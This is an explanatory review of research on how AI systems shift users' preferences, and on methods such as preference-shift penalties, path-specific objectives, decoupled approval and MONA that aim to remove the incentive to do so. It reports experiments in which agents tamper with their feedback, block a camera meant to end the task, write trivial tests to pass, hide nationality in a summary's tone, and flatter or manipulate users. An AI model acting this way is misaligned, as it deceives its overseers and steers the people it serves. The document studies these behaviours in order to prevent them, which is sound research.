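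$$P(x \mid s, u_t) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x}$$

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, and β measures how consistently the user picks what they like best. When β is zero, the user's tastes have no effect on their choices.

A neural network then estimates a user's next preferences from their past slates and choices. The formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logged choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers give the network a user's history, have the new recommender produce a slate, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. They average many such runs to get the forecast.

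Kasirzadeh and Evans had to write the rule by which their simulated users changed. Here the network learns that rule from data, and the researchers have to write only the rule for how users choose. That choice rule still matters a lot, because someone who clicks erratically may have weak tastes, or strong tastes that they follow carelessly, and the two cases can look identical in the logs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices, though this caused little trouble in their experiments. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong choice rule, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, and a worse rule produced worse estimates. Wrong rules also predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could detect some of these errors without observing preferences.

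### Safe shifts

The researchers list a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they trust not to be very harmful. They treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad preference shift.

One candidate for a safe shift is no shift, meaning that the user keeps their initial preferences, u_0. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, since people's tastes change anyway. Their other candidate is the "natural" shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so the researchers instead use u^rnd, the preferences a user would develop under a random recommender whose slates represent the whole catalogue.

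They measure the departure from a safe shift by asking how engaging the user's chosen items would have been if the user had followed the safe course:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

The items x_t are those the user picks under policy π, and u^π are the preferences the user develops under it.

Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but it can be zero or negative even when preferences have moved a long way. Suppose a user's taste has turned by 90 degrees. An item that perfectly matches the new taste scores 1 by the new preferences and 0 by the old ones, so it adds 1 to D. An item that perfectly matches the old taste adds −1, and an item halfway between them adds nothing. D therefore measures how much of the engagement depends on the shift, not how large the shift is. This makes it similar to Everitt and colleagues'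 test for an instrumental control incentive, which also holds the system's choice fixed. A penalty on D targets preference changes that increase engagement with the items shown, but a recommender could still change someone's preferences drastically without penalty if it kept showing items that would have suited them anyway.

The training objective subtracts both departures from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

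$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi}\big] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Because D itself contains the engagement term, this simplifies. In the experiments, the weights were equivalent to one third each, which makes the objective proportional to

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

The penalized recommender therefore gives equal weight to the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under a random feed.

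This objective can reward a recommender for keeping a user's preferences from changing. Without the random-feed judge, a single item can score 1 with both remaining judges if the user's taste hasn't moved, for a total of 2. If the taste has turned by 60 degrees, the best compromise scores about 0.87 with each, for a total of 1.73. Carroll and colleagues accept that optimizing for initial preferences alone would produce a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static". They combine the measures to hedge between several imperfect ideas of what is good for the user. But adding the random-feed judge only changes which taste is rewarded most. The recommender then does best if the user's taste settles midway between where it began and where a random feed would have taken it.

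### What the penalty did in simulation

In the simulation, every preference is an angle on a circle, and users start at around 130 degrees. They choose most consistently when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, and much more consistently at 270 than at 80. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender can gain by shifting users' preferences to 270 degrees.

The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy. The simulated users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the present one. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by filling their slates with one kind of content.

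A random feed moved most users towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon and no penalty drove them towards 270 degrees instead, and a myopic one pushed them the same way more weakly. The researchers then trained both kinds with the penalty. The table shows total engagement with the items users chose, as scored by each of the three judges:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
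|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but judging by their initial preferences, users would on average have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing. The penalty raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. A company that already used the myopic recommender would lose about 8 per cent of its engagement by switching to the penalized long-horizon one.

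After users' preferences had partly changed, the penalized long-horizon recommender's choices suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Its departure from initial preferences was therefore −0.93, so that part of the penalty acted as a bonus.

The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, so its large rise shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Plots of the users' preferences give a partly separate check. Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts, which is an improvement only if those shifts really are safe. The researchers also chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and they note that real settings may differ.

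### Errors in the user model

These results come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A company would not want to expose real people to a half-trained recommender that might manipulate them, so it would train against the neural network's forecasts instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty reduced engagement by 14 per cent, from 6.40 to 5.48. This drop was smaller than with direct training, mainly because the unpenalized recommender had learned from an imperfect model and was worse at raising engagement. The penalized recommender still scored 5.61 when judged by users' initial preferences.

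A company would also have to rely on the network to tell it whether a recommender was safe. For scores by random-feed preferences, the network's estimates compare with the true values as follows:

| Recommender (long-horizon) | True score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on users | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| No penalty, trained on the network | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| With penalty, trained on users | 4.57 | 3.88 |
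| With penalty, trained on the network | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The network's estimates were accurate for the recommender that least needed checking but badly wrong for the two that shifted people's preferences most, estimating a positive score for each when the true score was negative. The network still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones on the sum of the three scores, which supports using it to compare recommenders but not to certify that one is safe.

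A recommender trained against a model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by changing people in a way the model doesn't register. That doesn't seem to have happened here. The network was just as wrong about the unpenalized recommender that trained on users, which had no chance to exploit it, as about the one that trained against the network. More likely, both unpenalized recommenders moved users to parts of the circle that were rare in the network's training data. The network also slightly underestimated the total score of the penalized recommender that had trained against it (15.15, when the true value was 15.52). But this recommender could choose from only six kinds of slate, which gave it few ways to exploit the network, far fewer than a chatbot that composes its own sentences would have.

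The test also made the random baseline easier to estimate. Half of the training data came from a recommender that showed an evenly mixed feed 80 per cent of the time, so the data included a lot of behaviour under a feed very like a random one. The researchers chose this data to represent a platform that had already tried similar policies. Even then, the network was somewhat worse at estimating how a particular user would have developed under a random feed than at its other tasks.

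### A random feed is still a feed

An experiment can show how a random feed changes a group of people on average, but nobody can observe how that feed would have changed a particular person who spent the same month on a different one. The baseline for each user therefore always has to be estimated with a model.

A random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it moved most users away from 130 degrees, so the penalty favored recommenders that suited the preferences users would have had after seeing the random feed. On a real platform, a random selection of videos would bore most users, and many would leave. More familiar alternatives aren't neutral either, as Guess and colleagues' Facebook experiment showed for the chronological feed.

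In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues list other baselines that researchers have used, including a chronological feed, a different recommender and no platform. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 30 per cent of a person's clicks go to politics under the current recommender, but 20 per cent would under a random feed and 40 per cent under a chronological one. The recommender has then increased the person's interest in politics compared with the random feed, but reduced it compared with the chronological one.

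Carroll and colleagues reply that any claim of influence needs a baseline for comparison, and that an idealized policy of doing nothing is still useful for theory. They recommend extra caution where it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean. A designer can follow that advice without knowing the right baseline, but can't use it to calculate a penalty.

### Judging by the person who would have been

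The 2024 paper includes two objectives that make the role of the baseline explicit. Both use the DR-MDP framework, where θ is the person's cognitive state, and both compare the system's policy with an inaction policy, π_noop. The natural-shift reward scores each step according to the states the person would probably have been in if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)\Big]$$

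This is the general form of the random-feed term in the 2022 method. It improves on initial reward because it allows for growth that would have happened without the AI. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy thought patterns without the therapy chatbot, the chatbot has to satisfy the preferences he would have had after questioning them.

The system can't raise its reward by changing the preferences used to score it, but it may still change the person who has to live with the results. In one of the paper's examples, readers enjoy clickbait at first, but it leaves them disillusioned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives clickbait 5 points and ordinary news 3, while a disillusioned reader gives clickbait 0 and news 2. If doing nothing means showing ordinary news, the reader would have stayed trusting, so the natural-shift reward credits the system with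 5 points for every piece of clickbait, although the real reader enjoys only the first. Derek, the aspiring poet, would have kept his ambition if left alone, so this objective treats him just as initial reward does.

The second objective maximizes real-time reward but forbids influence outright:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

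The constraint requires the person's cognitive states to follow exactly the same course, with the same probabilities, as if the system had done nothing. This protects Derek, Bob and the reader of clickbait. But in all five of the paper's worked examples, the optimal policy under the constraint is the default, which is to do nothing or, in the clickbait case, to show the ordinary news.

That outcome extends beyond the examples. Because the constraint covers beliefs too, even telling someone a useful fact may violate it. The system can choose only between actions that affect the person in the same way as inaction, such as booking one of two equally convenient flights. An AI personal trainer could never encourage Diana to exercise, and an AI tutor or therapist could not do its job without violating the constraint.

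### Influence budgets

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise under the name "bounded influence", which allows a system to shift preferences up to a limit. Let π₀ be the baseline policy and d a measure of distance between preferences. The gap at step t is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where θ_t now stands for the person's preferences alone. A policy is admissible only if it satisfies both

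$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The first condition sets a cumulative budget, B, and the second is meant to limit how fast preferences change.

Suppose someone's interest in politics would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale without the system. The designers set the budget at 50 points and the per-step limit at 10, and each step is a week. The system raises the person's interest by 2 points a week for five weeks and then leaves it at 30:

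| Week | Gap from baseline | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 50 |
| 8 | 10 | 60 |

The person's interest stops changing after week 5, but the remaining gap keeps using up the budget, and by week 8 the policy is inadmissible. Although the budget is meant to restrain influence, complying with it would require the system to influence the person further, by bringing their interest back to 20 by week 8, even if they were happy with the new interest.

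The per-step limit doesn't work as intended either, because it restricts the size of the gap and not the speed of the change. A system could raise the person's interest by 10 points in the first week, or later move it from 10 points above the baseline to 10 points below within a week, without the gap ever exceeding 10. Limiting the change from one step to the next would fix this.

A third problem is that the formula averages over possible outcomes before measuring the distance. A policy that is equally likely to push someone 15 points up or 15 points down leaves their expected preferences at the baseline, so it uses none of the budget. Measuring the distance for each outcome before averaging would count both shifts. These are flaws in the formula rather than in the idea of a budget, and *Constructive Alignment* presents its mathematics as a sketch. It reports no experiments and leaves open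 how to choose the distance, the limits and the baseline.

### Good changes

Helping someone lose interest in gambling counts against the budget as much as creating that interest, whether or not the person asked to change. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. It suggests that designers might use other baselines in some settings, such as comparing an educational system with a human tutor. With that baseline, a student could come to love mathematics without using up the budget, but only because the designers had already decided that a tutor's influence is good.

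Carroll and colleagues similarly conceded in 2022 that their list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. They describe a large departure from these shifts as a reason to investigate, which is sensible when people use the measure to audit a finished recommender. But during training, the penalty automatically steers the recommender away from every profitable departure, good or bad, without anyone investigating.

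The best defence of these penalties is that leaving them out also involves a judgment. A recommender that maximizes engagement alone gives no weight to how it changes its users, and Carroll and colleagues argue that this weight shouldn't be zero. That is a good reason to measure preference shifts and be wary of large ones, but it gives less support to any particular penalty, since penalizing shifts from a badly chosen baseline can itself reward a system for steering people.

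### Trying it on real people

Carroll and colleagues tested the 2022 method only in simulation, and their 2024 paper leaves work with real human data to future research. A platform could start by testing the method's forecasts of preference shifts, which doesn't require deciding which shifts are safe. It could train the user model on old logs, predict how a new feed would change people's tastes, and then show that feed to a random group. Giving this group and a control group the same taste test afterwards would show whether the forecast was right on average. It would be most useful to test the feeds expected to change tastes the most, because in simulation the user model was least reliable for large shifts, but a company should also be most reluctant to try those feeds.

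A chatbot would need a different user model. People reply to it in their own words instead of picking from a slate, so developers can't apply the formula that links preferences to choices. They could ask users to choose between two answers, but reading the answers can change what users want before they choose. The model would have to separate users' original preferences from the answers' influence before it could estimate a shift.

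## Removing the incentive to influence

A penalty gives a system a reason to keep people close to some baseline. A designer can instead try to train the system so that it gets no reward for changing people. The two approaches differ when someone changes for other reasons. If a friend gets a user interested in politics, a system penalized for departures from the user's old tastes may have an incentive to steer them back. A system with no incentive to influence the user's tastes can start recommending political videos.

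A system with no incentive to influence people may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour. A video feed trained on this objective would get no reward for influencing users, but a month of random videos could still change what they like.

### Training for the present step

The simplest way to remove the incentive to influence people is myopic training, which counts only the reward for the current action. Like a system that makes a new plan at every step, a system trained this way avoids converting Bob to conspiracy theories, but if he has already converted, it keeps showing him conspiracy content.

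Researchers disagreed about whether a short horizon reduces influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon. First, the horizon limits what influence is possible, since a system trained to look only five steps ahead can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone. Second, it determines whether influence is worthwhile for the system. Converting Bob, for example, takes one step but becomes worthwhile only when the horizon reaches three steps. Third, a short horizon can keep the system from accounting for the long-term downsides of influence.

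Their example of a hidden cost is clickbait that leaves readers disillusioned. In the invented scores used earlier, a trusting reader gives clickbait 5 points and news 3, while a disillusioned reader gives clickbait 0 and news 2. Suppose that disillusionment lasts. A myopic system shows a trusting reader clickbait, because 5 is more than 3. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 7 points, but news followed by clickbait earns 8, so a system that plans two steps ahead starts with news. If it replans at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

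Lengthening a system's planning horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a horizon long enough to reveal the downside of clickbait might also be long enough for a system to discover how to form habits. The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In one example they constructed, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to 15, and suboptimal again from 16.

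A designer may also misjudge how myopic a system is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers regularly retrain the predictions on new data. Each choice looks myopic, but the predictions include what users would watch after that video if the previous version kept making the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method, which converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Real platforms may not reach that policy, because they add filters and their users keep changing.

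### Scoring actions as if they changed nobody

Myopic training ignores all later consequences, including harmless ones. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose ignoring only the consequences that pass through certain variables, which they call delicate. A variable, such as a person's political beliefs, is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

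Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables developed as they would have under some default action. Write a for the action, ā for the default, Z for the person's preferences and U for total reward:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\;Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

Suppose a recommender shows a user two videos. The user clicks on cooking 30 per cent of the time and on politics 20 per cent of the time, but seeing one political video raises the click rate for the next one to 60 per cent. The default is to show cooking, which changes nothing. The expected clicks are:

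| Videos shown | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cooking, then politics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Politics, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Politics, then politics | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An ordinary long-horizon recommender shows politics twice. The path-specific recommender scores the second political video at the old rate of 20 per cent, so it shows cooking. Scoring the video this way removes the instrumental control incentive on the user's taste. If something else makes the user keen on politics after the first video, the recommender starts from the new taste and shows politics.

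Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path, but it uses the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

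The method does not control side effects. Like a myopic system, the path-specific recommender would show politics to a user who already clicked on it 35 per cent of the time, and the user would become just as keen on politics as under the myopic system. The method also removes reasons to avoid harm. If trust is one of the delicate variables, the system shows clickbait however long its horizon, as it would under the natural-shift reward. A designer could leave trust out of the delicate variables, but the system would then have an incentive to win trust by any effective means.

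Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. Making someone type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Their method assumes that people's preferences are similarly at risk from deliberate influence but not from accidental influence.

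Their simulation did not meet this condition. It used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site and treated visitors' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. The method slowed the drift in interests but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Interests drifted somewhat even under a completely random recommender, because simulated visitors always became more interested in whatever they saw.

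Applying the method to real people also requires a causal diagram of how they respond. Everitt and colleagues note that the causal relationships often follow from a designer's own choices, but the way a user's mind works does not. An experiment also cannot measure the score beyond one step, because it would have to show the user the first video, to produce its effects on everything else, and also not show it, to reveal the taste the user would otherwise have had. Designers would have to simulate the user under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how tastes drift, or hold tastes at their current values.

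### Learning a goal without steering the answer

The methods so far take the reward as given. An assistant that learns what its user wants while working for them can also gain reward by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, and a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1 point for becoming one. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Even if asking her lost the child a point under either goal, the child would still ask her, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 from asking the father.

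A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it learns. This still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is meant to learn to win for that side. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent gains by switching them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

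A stronger condition, uninfluenceable, rules this out. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, μ a possible environment and R a reward function:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but each environment already determines how likely each reward function is. In the career example, this holds if the parents are sure to agree, because asking either one then only reveals their shared answer.

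Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid where they could ask a parent or go straight for a reward. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with a riggable process learned never to ask. As long as it didn't ask, it could count half the value of the banker's money, so its expected score was 4.9 points. Its score was −0.1 when judged by the answer the parents would have given. An assistant with this flaw might avoid asking whether its user really wants something, because the answer could make its job harder.

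A system that relies on user feedback breaks the assumption that the feedback reveals a settled fact. If an assistant has changed what its user wants, the user's honest answer is partly a result of the assistant's own actions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They show that any process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed policy, or had never been switched on. For a user's tastes, this requires the same unobservable baseline as the penalties.

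The condition also does not constrain click recommenders. Their reward function is fixed, so they meet the condition automatically and can still increase their reward by changing their users.

### Rating one action while taking another

Decoupled approval is designed for cases where a system's action distorts the feedback on that action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and could learn to make that user easier to satisfy. In their method, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the user to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The ratings are meant to take long-term consequences into account, so the system can optimize each rating without planning for later ones.

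The earlier example of flattery shows why this can work. Plain answers earn 5 points and flattering ones 0, but flattery adds 20 points to any rating. If the user rates each answer after receiving it, flattery gets 20 and plain answers get 5. Now suppose the system flatters with probability p but asks about a separately drawn answer. The average ratings are

$$\text{plain: } 5 + 20p \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 20p$$

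Plain answers lead by 5 points however often the system flatters, so training favours them.

This depends on the distortion raising all ratings equally, which a preference shift usually doesn't do. If flattery gives the user a taste for flattery, it might add 20 points to ratings of flattering answers but only 5 to ratings of plain ones. The average ratings are then 20p for flattering answers and 5 + 5p for plain ones, so flattery comes out ahead once the system flatters more than a third of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that the method may still work if the system rarely takes them. A chatbot that already flatters often might start above that threshold. Another problem with chatbots is that users have to read an answer to rate it, and reading it may influence the rating.

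Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving them. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in this way in 78 per cent of episodes. A similar agent based on Q-learning that optimized approval myopically did so in 26 per cent, and decoupling reduced this to 12 per cent. With another training method, decoupling cut tampering from 18 to 6 per cent, the same rate as for an agent trained on secure feedback. Most of the reduction therefore came before decoupling. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so flattery could not have changed it.

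### Borrowing a judge's foresight

Sebastian Farquhar later led another team that developed a similar idea for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system myopically but let a judge supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The judge must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A system that sets up a profitable trick for later gains nothing from it unless the judge already thinks the first move is a good one.

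In one experiment comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the code easy to write. The code scored well on those tests but poorly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the thorough set.

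In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but was more doubtful about the same finances when the researchers changed the teacher's nationality to English. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

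The third experiment, set in a simple grid, most closely resembles the case of an AI changing a user for later gain. The agent could earn extra reward by first blocking a camera that was supposed to end the task. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, while the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the judge's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

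The protection fails if approval depends on results. In the loan task, the hidden signals came back when the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the summary. A chatbot company that replaced the judge's forecast with data on whether users returned the next month would make the same mistake.

None of these experiments included a person whose preferences could change. For a chatbot, MONA should remove the incentive to influence a user over several replies to earn a later reward, provided the judge doesn't reward that influence itself. But a judge asked to predict whether users will come back may approve of replies that make users dependent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still gain by misleading the judge, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. Most of the harmful behaviour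 in Williams and colleagues' simulations needed only one or two replies.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A judge would probably have marked it down. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough for those. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

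### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What designers need | What they give up | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | The true horizon of the metrics and of any selection between versions | Benefits that take several steps | Clickbait and flattery that pay at once |
| Path-specific objective | A list of delicate variables and a forecast of their default course | Credit for good changes, such as teaching | Side effects, including harmful ones |
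| Uninfluenceable learning | A settled fact about what people want | Freedom to correct the goal as the system runs | Changes that make a fixed goal easier to meet |
| Decoupled approval | Ratings of actions the system didn't take | Some efficiency, because human ratings are costly | Shifts in favour of the action taken |
| MONA | A judge who can tell which steps will help | Good plans the judge can't foresee | Flattery in one reply, and anything the judge approves |

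For a recommender, a path-specific objective has an advantage over a penalty when the forecast of users' tastes is wrong. The system would serve people badly by catering to tastes they don't have, but it would gain nothing by giving them those tastes, whereas a penalized system would. For a chatbot, MONA is easier to apply because it needs no model of how each user's preferences develop, though the judge has to recognize harmful influence in a single reply.

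Side effects may matter more than either choice. Suppose ChatGPT validated people's feelings only because they liked being validated at the time. Removing any incentive to change people would then not have stopped them from coming to prefer confiding in a chatbot. Developers would still need to measure how users change.

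## Deciding which influence is acceptable

Once developers know how a system changes people, they still have to decide which changes to prevent. Preventing all of them would be the simplest rule, but it would also rule out useful changes. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) attribute a version of this rule to Krueger and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose early work treats all intentional influence as manipulation, even if it does no harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that the rule would condemn software that learns which order of maths exercises teaches students best. Such software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it has to act on that incentive to be useful. A student might also want their preferences changed, and ask a video recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

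The same goes for preferences. A therapist tries to weaken a gambler's urge to gamble, and someone who reads a good argument against factory farming may lose the wish to eat meat. *Constructive Alignment* points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, and cites Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit.

Any better rule should handle the following case. Alice told her assistant to refuse to order her unhealthy food. Months later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant could order it, refuse, or remind her of her earlier instruction and then do as she asks. It may also have spent those months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied.

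### Judging the means

One approach is to ask how a change came about instead of whether the new preference is better. On this view, honest persuasion is acceptable and manipulation isn't. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but Carroll and colleagues find that most definitions draw on four factors:

| Factor | When it is present | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The influence would raise the system's reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive, or may manipulate someone by chance without one |
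| Intent | The system acts as if it had planned the influence to further its objective | Researchers have no agreed test for this |
| Covertness | The person doesn't realize how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear how much the person has to know |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system hadn't acted | Somebody has to decide what counts as worse off |

An assistant that soothes Alice could meet all four conditions. It has an incentive to soothe her if its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. Researchers could test for intent by retraining it in a setting where soothing has no effect on her satisfaction and seeing whether it stops. The soothing is covert if she takes it for ordinary sympathy, whereas reminding her of her own request would not be covert. The soothing is harmful if it makes her health worse.

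Covertness matters most for distinguishing manipulation from persuasion. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them and agrees to it has been persuaded. But covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed a system trying to change them may prompt them to say yes. They may also misunderstand the system, as its designers sometimes do. A user who knows that an assistant is an AI may not know that its training rewarded it for keeping them satisfied.

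It isn't clear that manipulation has to be covert. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, had rejected that requirement a year earlier in a paper with Matija Franklin, which held that people can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works. Open influence can also be strong. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation changed far more minds than the covert remarks did.

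Judging the means also doesn't settle whether the assistant should order the burger, because either ordering it openly or refusing openly would avoid manipulation.

### What people want to want

A second approach lets the person being influenced decide which changes are acceptable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some users like what a recommender does to their tastes. The system therefore has to learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may like a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a taste they acquire by learning about something but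 resent the same taste if an advertiser gave it to them.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also tell users what it believes they like and let them correct it. In their fast food example, which fits Alice's case, passing a restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. By this reasoning, an assistant would treat Alice's craving as temporary and give more weight to her earlier instruction.

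Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a stricter version of Alice's request. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit land, and signs a document that will give it to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he would regard the man asking as a corrupted later self. Even if Parfit was right about abandoned desires, the wife also made a promise, and it isn't obvious that her older husband can release her from it. Alice's instruction was likewise more than a past desire, because she gave it to bind the person who would later want the burger.

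But people can change their minds about such instructions for good reasons. Alice may have learned that her illness has nothing to do with diet, or decided that worrying about food was making her miserable. If she says "forget what I said," she could be expressing a craving or a new meta-preference. Some meta-preferences are also dangerous. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely want to stop wanting food, and few people would want an assistant to help with that.

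Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection, which is that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the user's preferences with their full approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. If months of soothing have made Alice want to be someone who doesn't worry about her health, asking her what she wants to want will only confirm the change.

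Consent has a further problem when the change is large. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have imagined and also change what they care about. People can't make a fully informed choice about such an experience in advance, because they don't know what it will be like for the person they will become. Someone deciding whether to make a chatbot their closest confidant for the next ten years may face the same problem.

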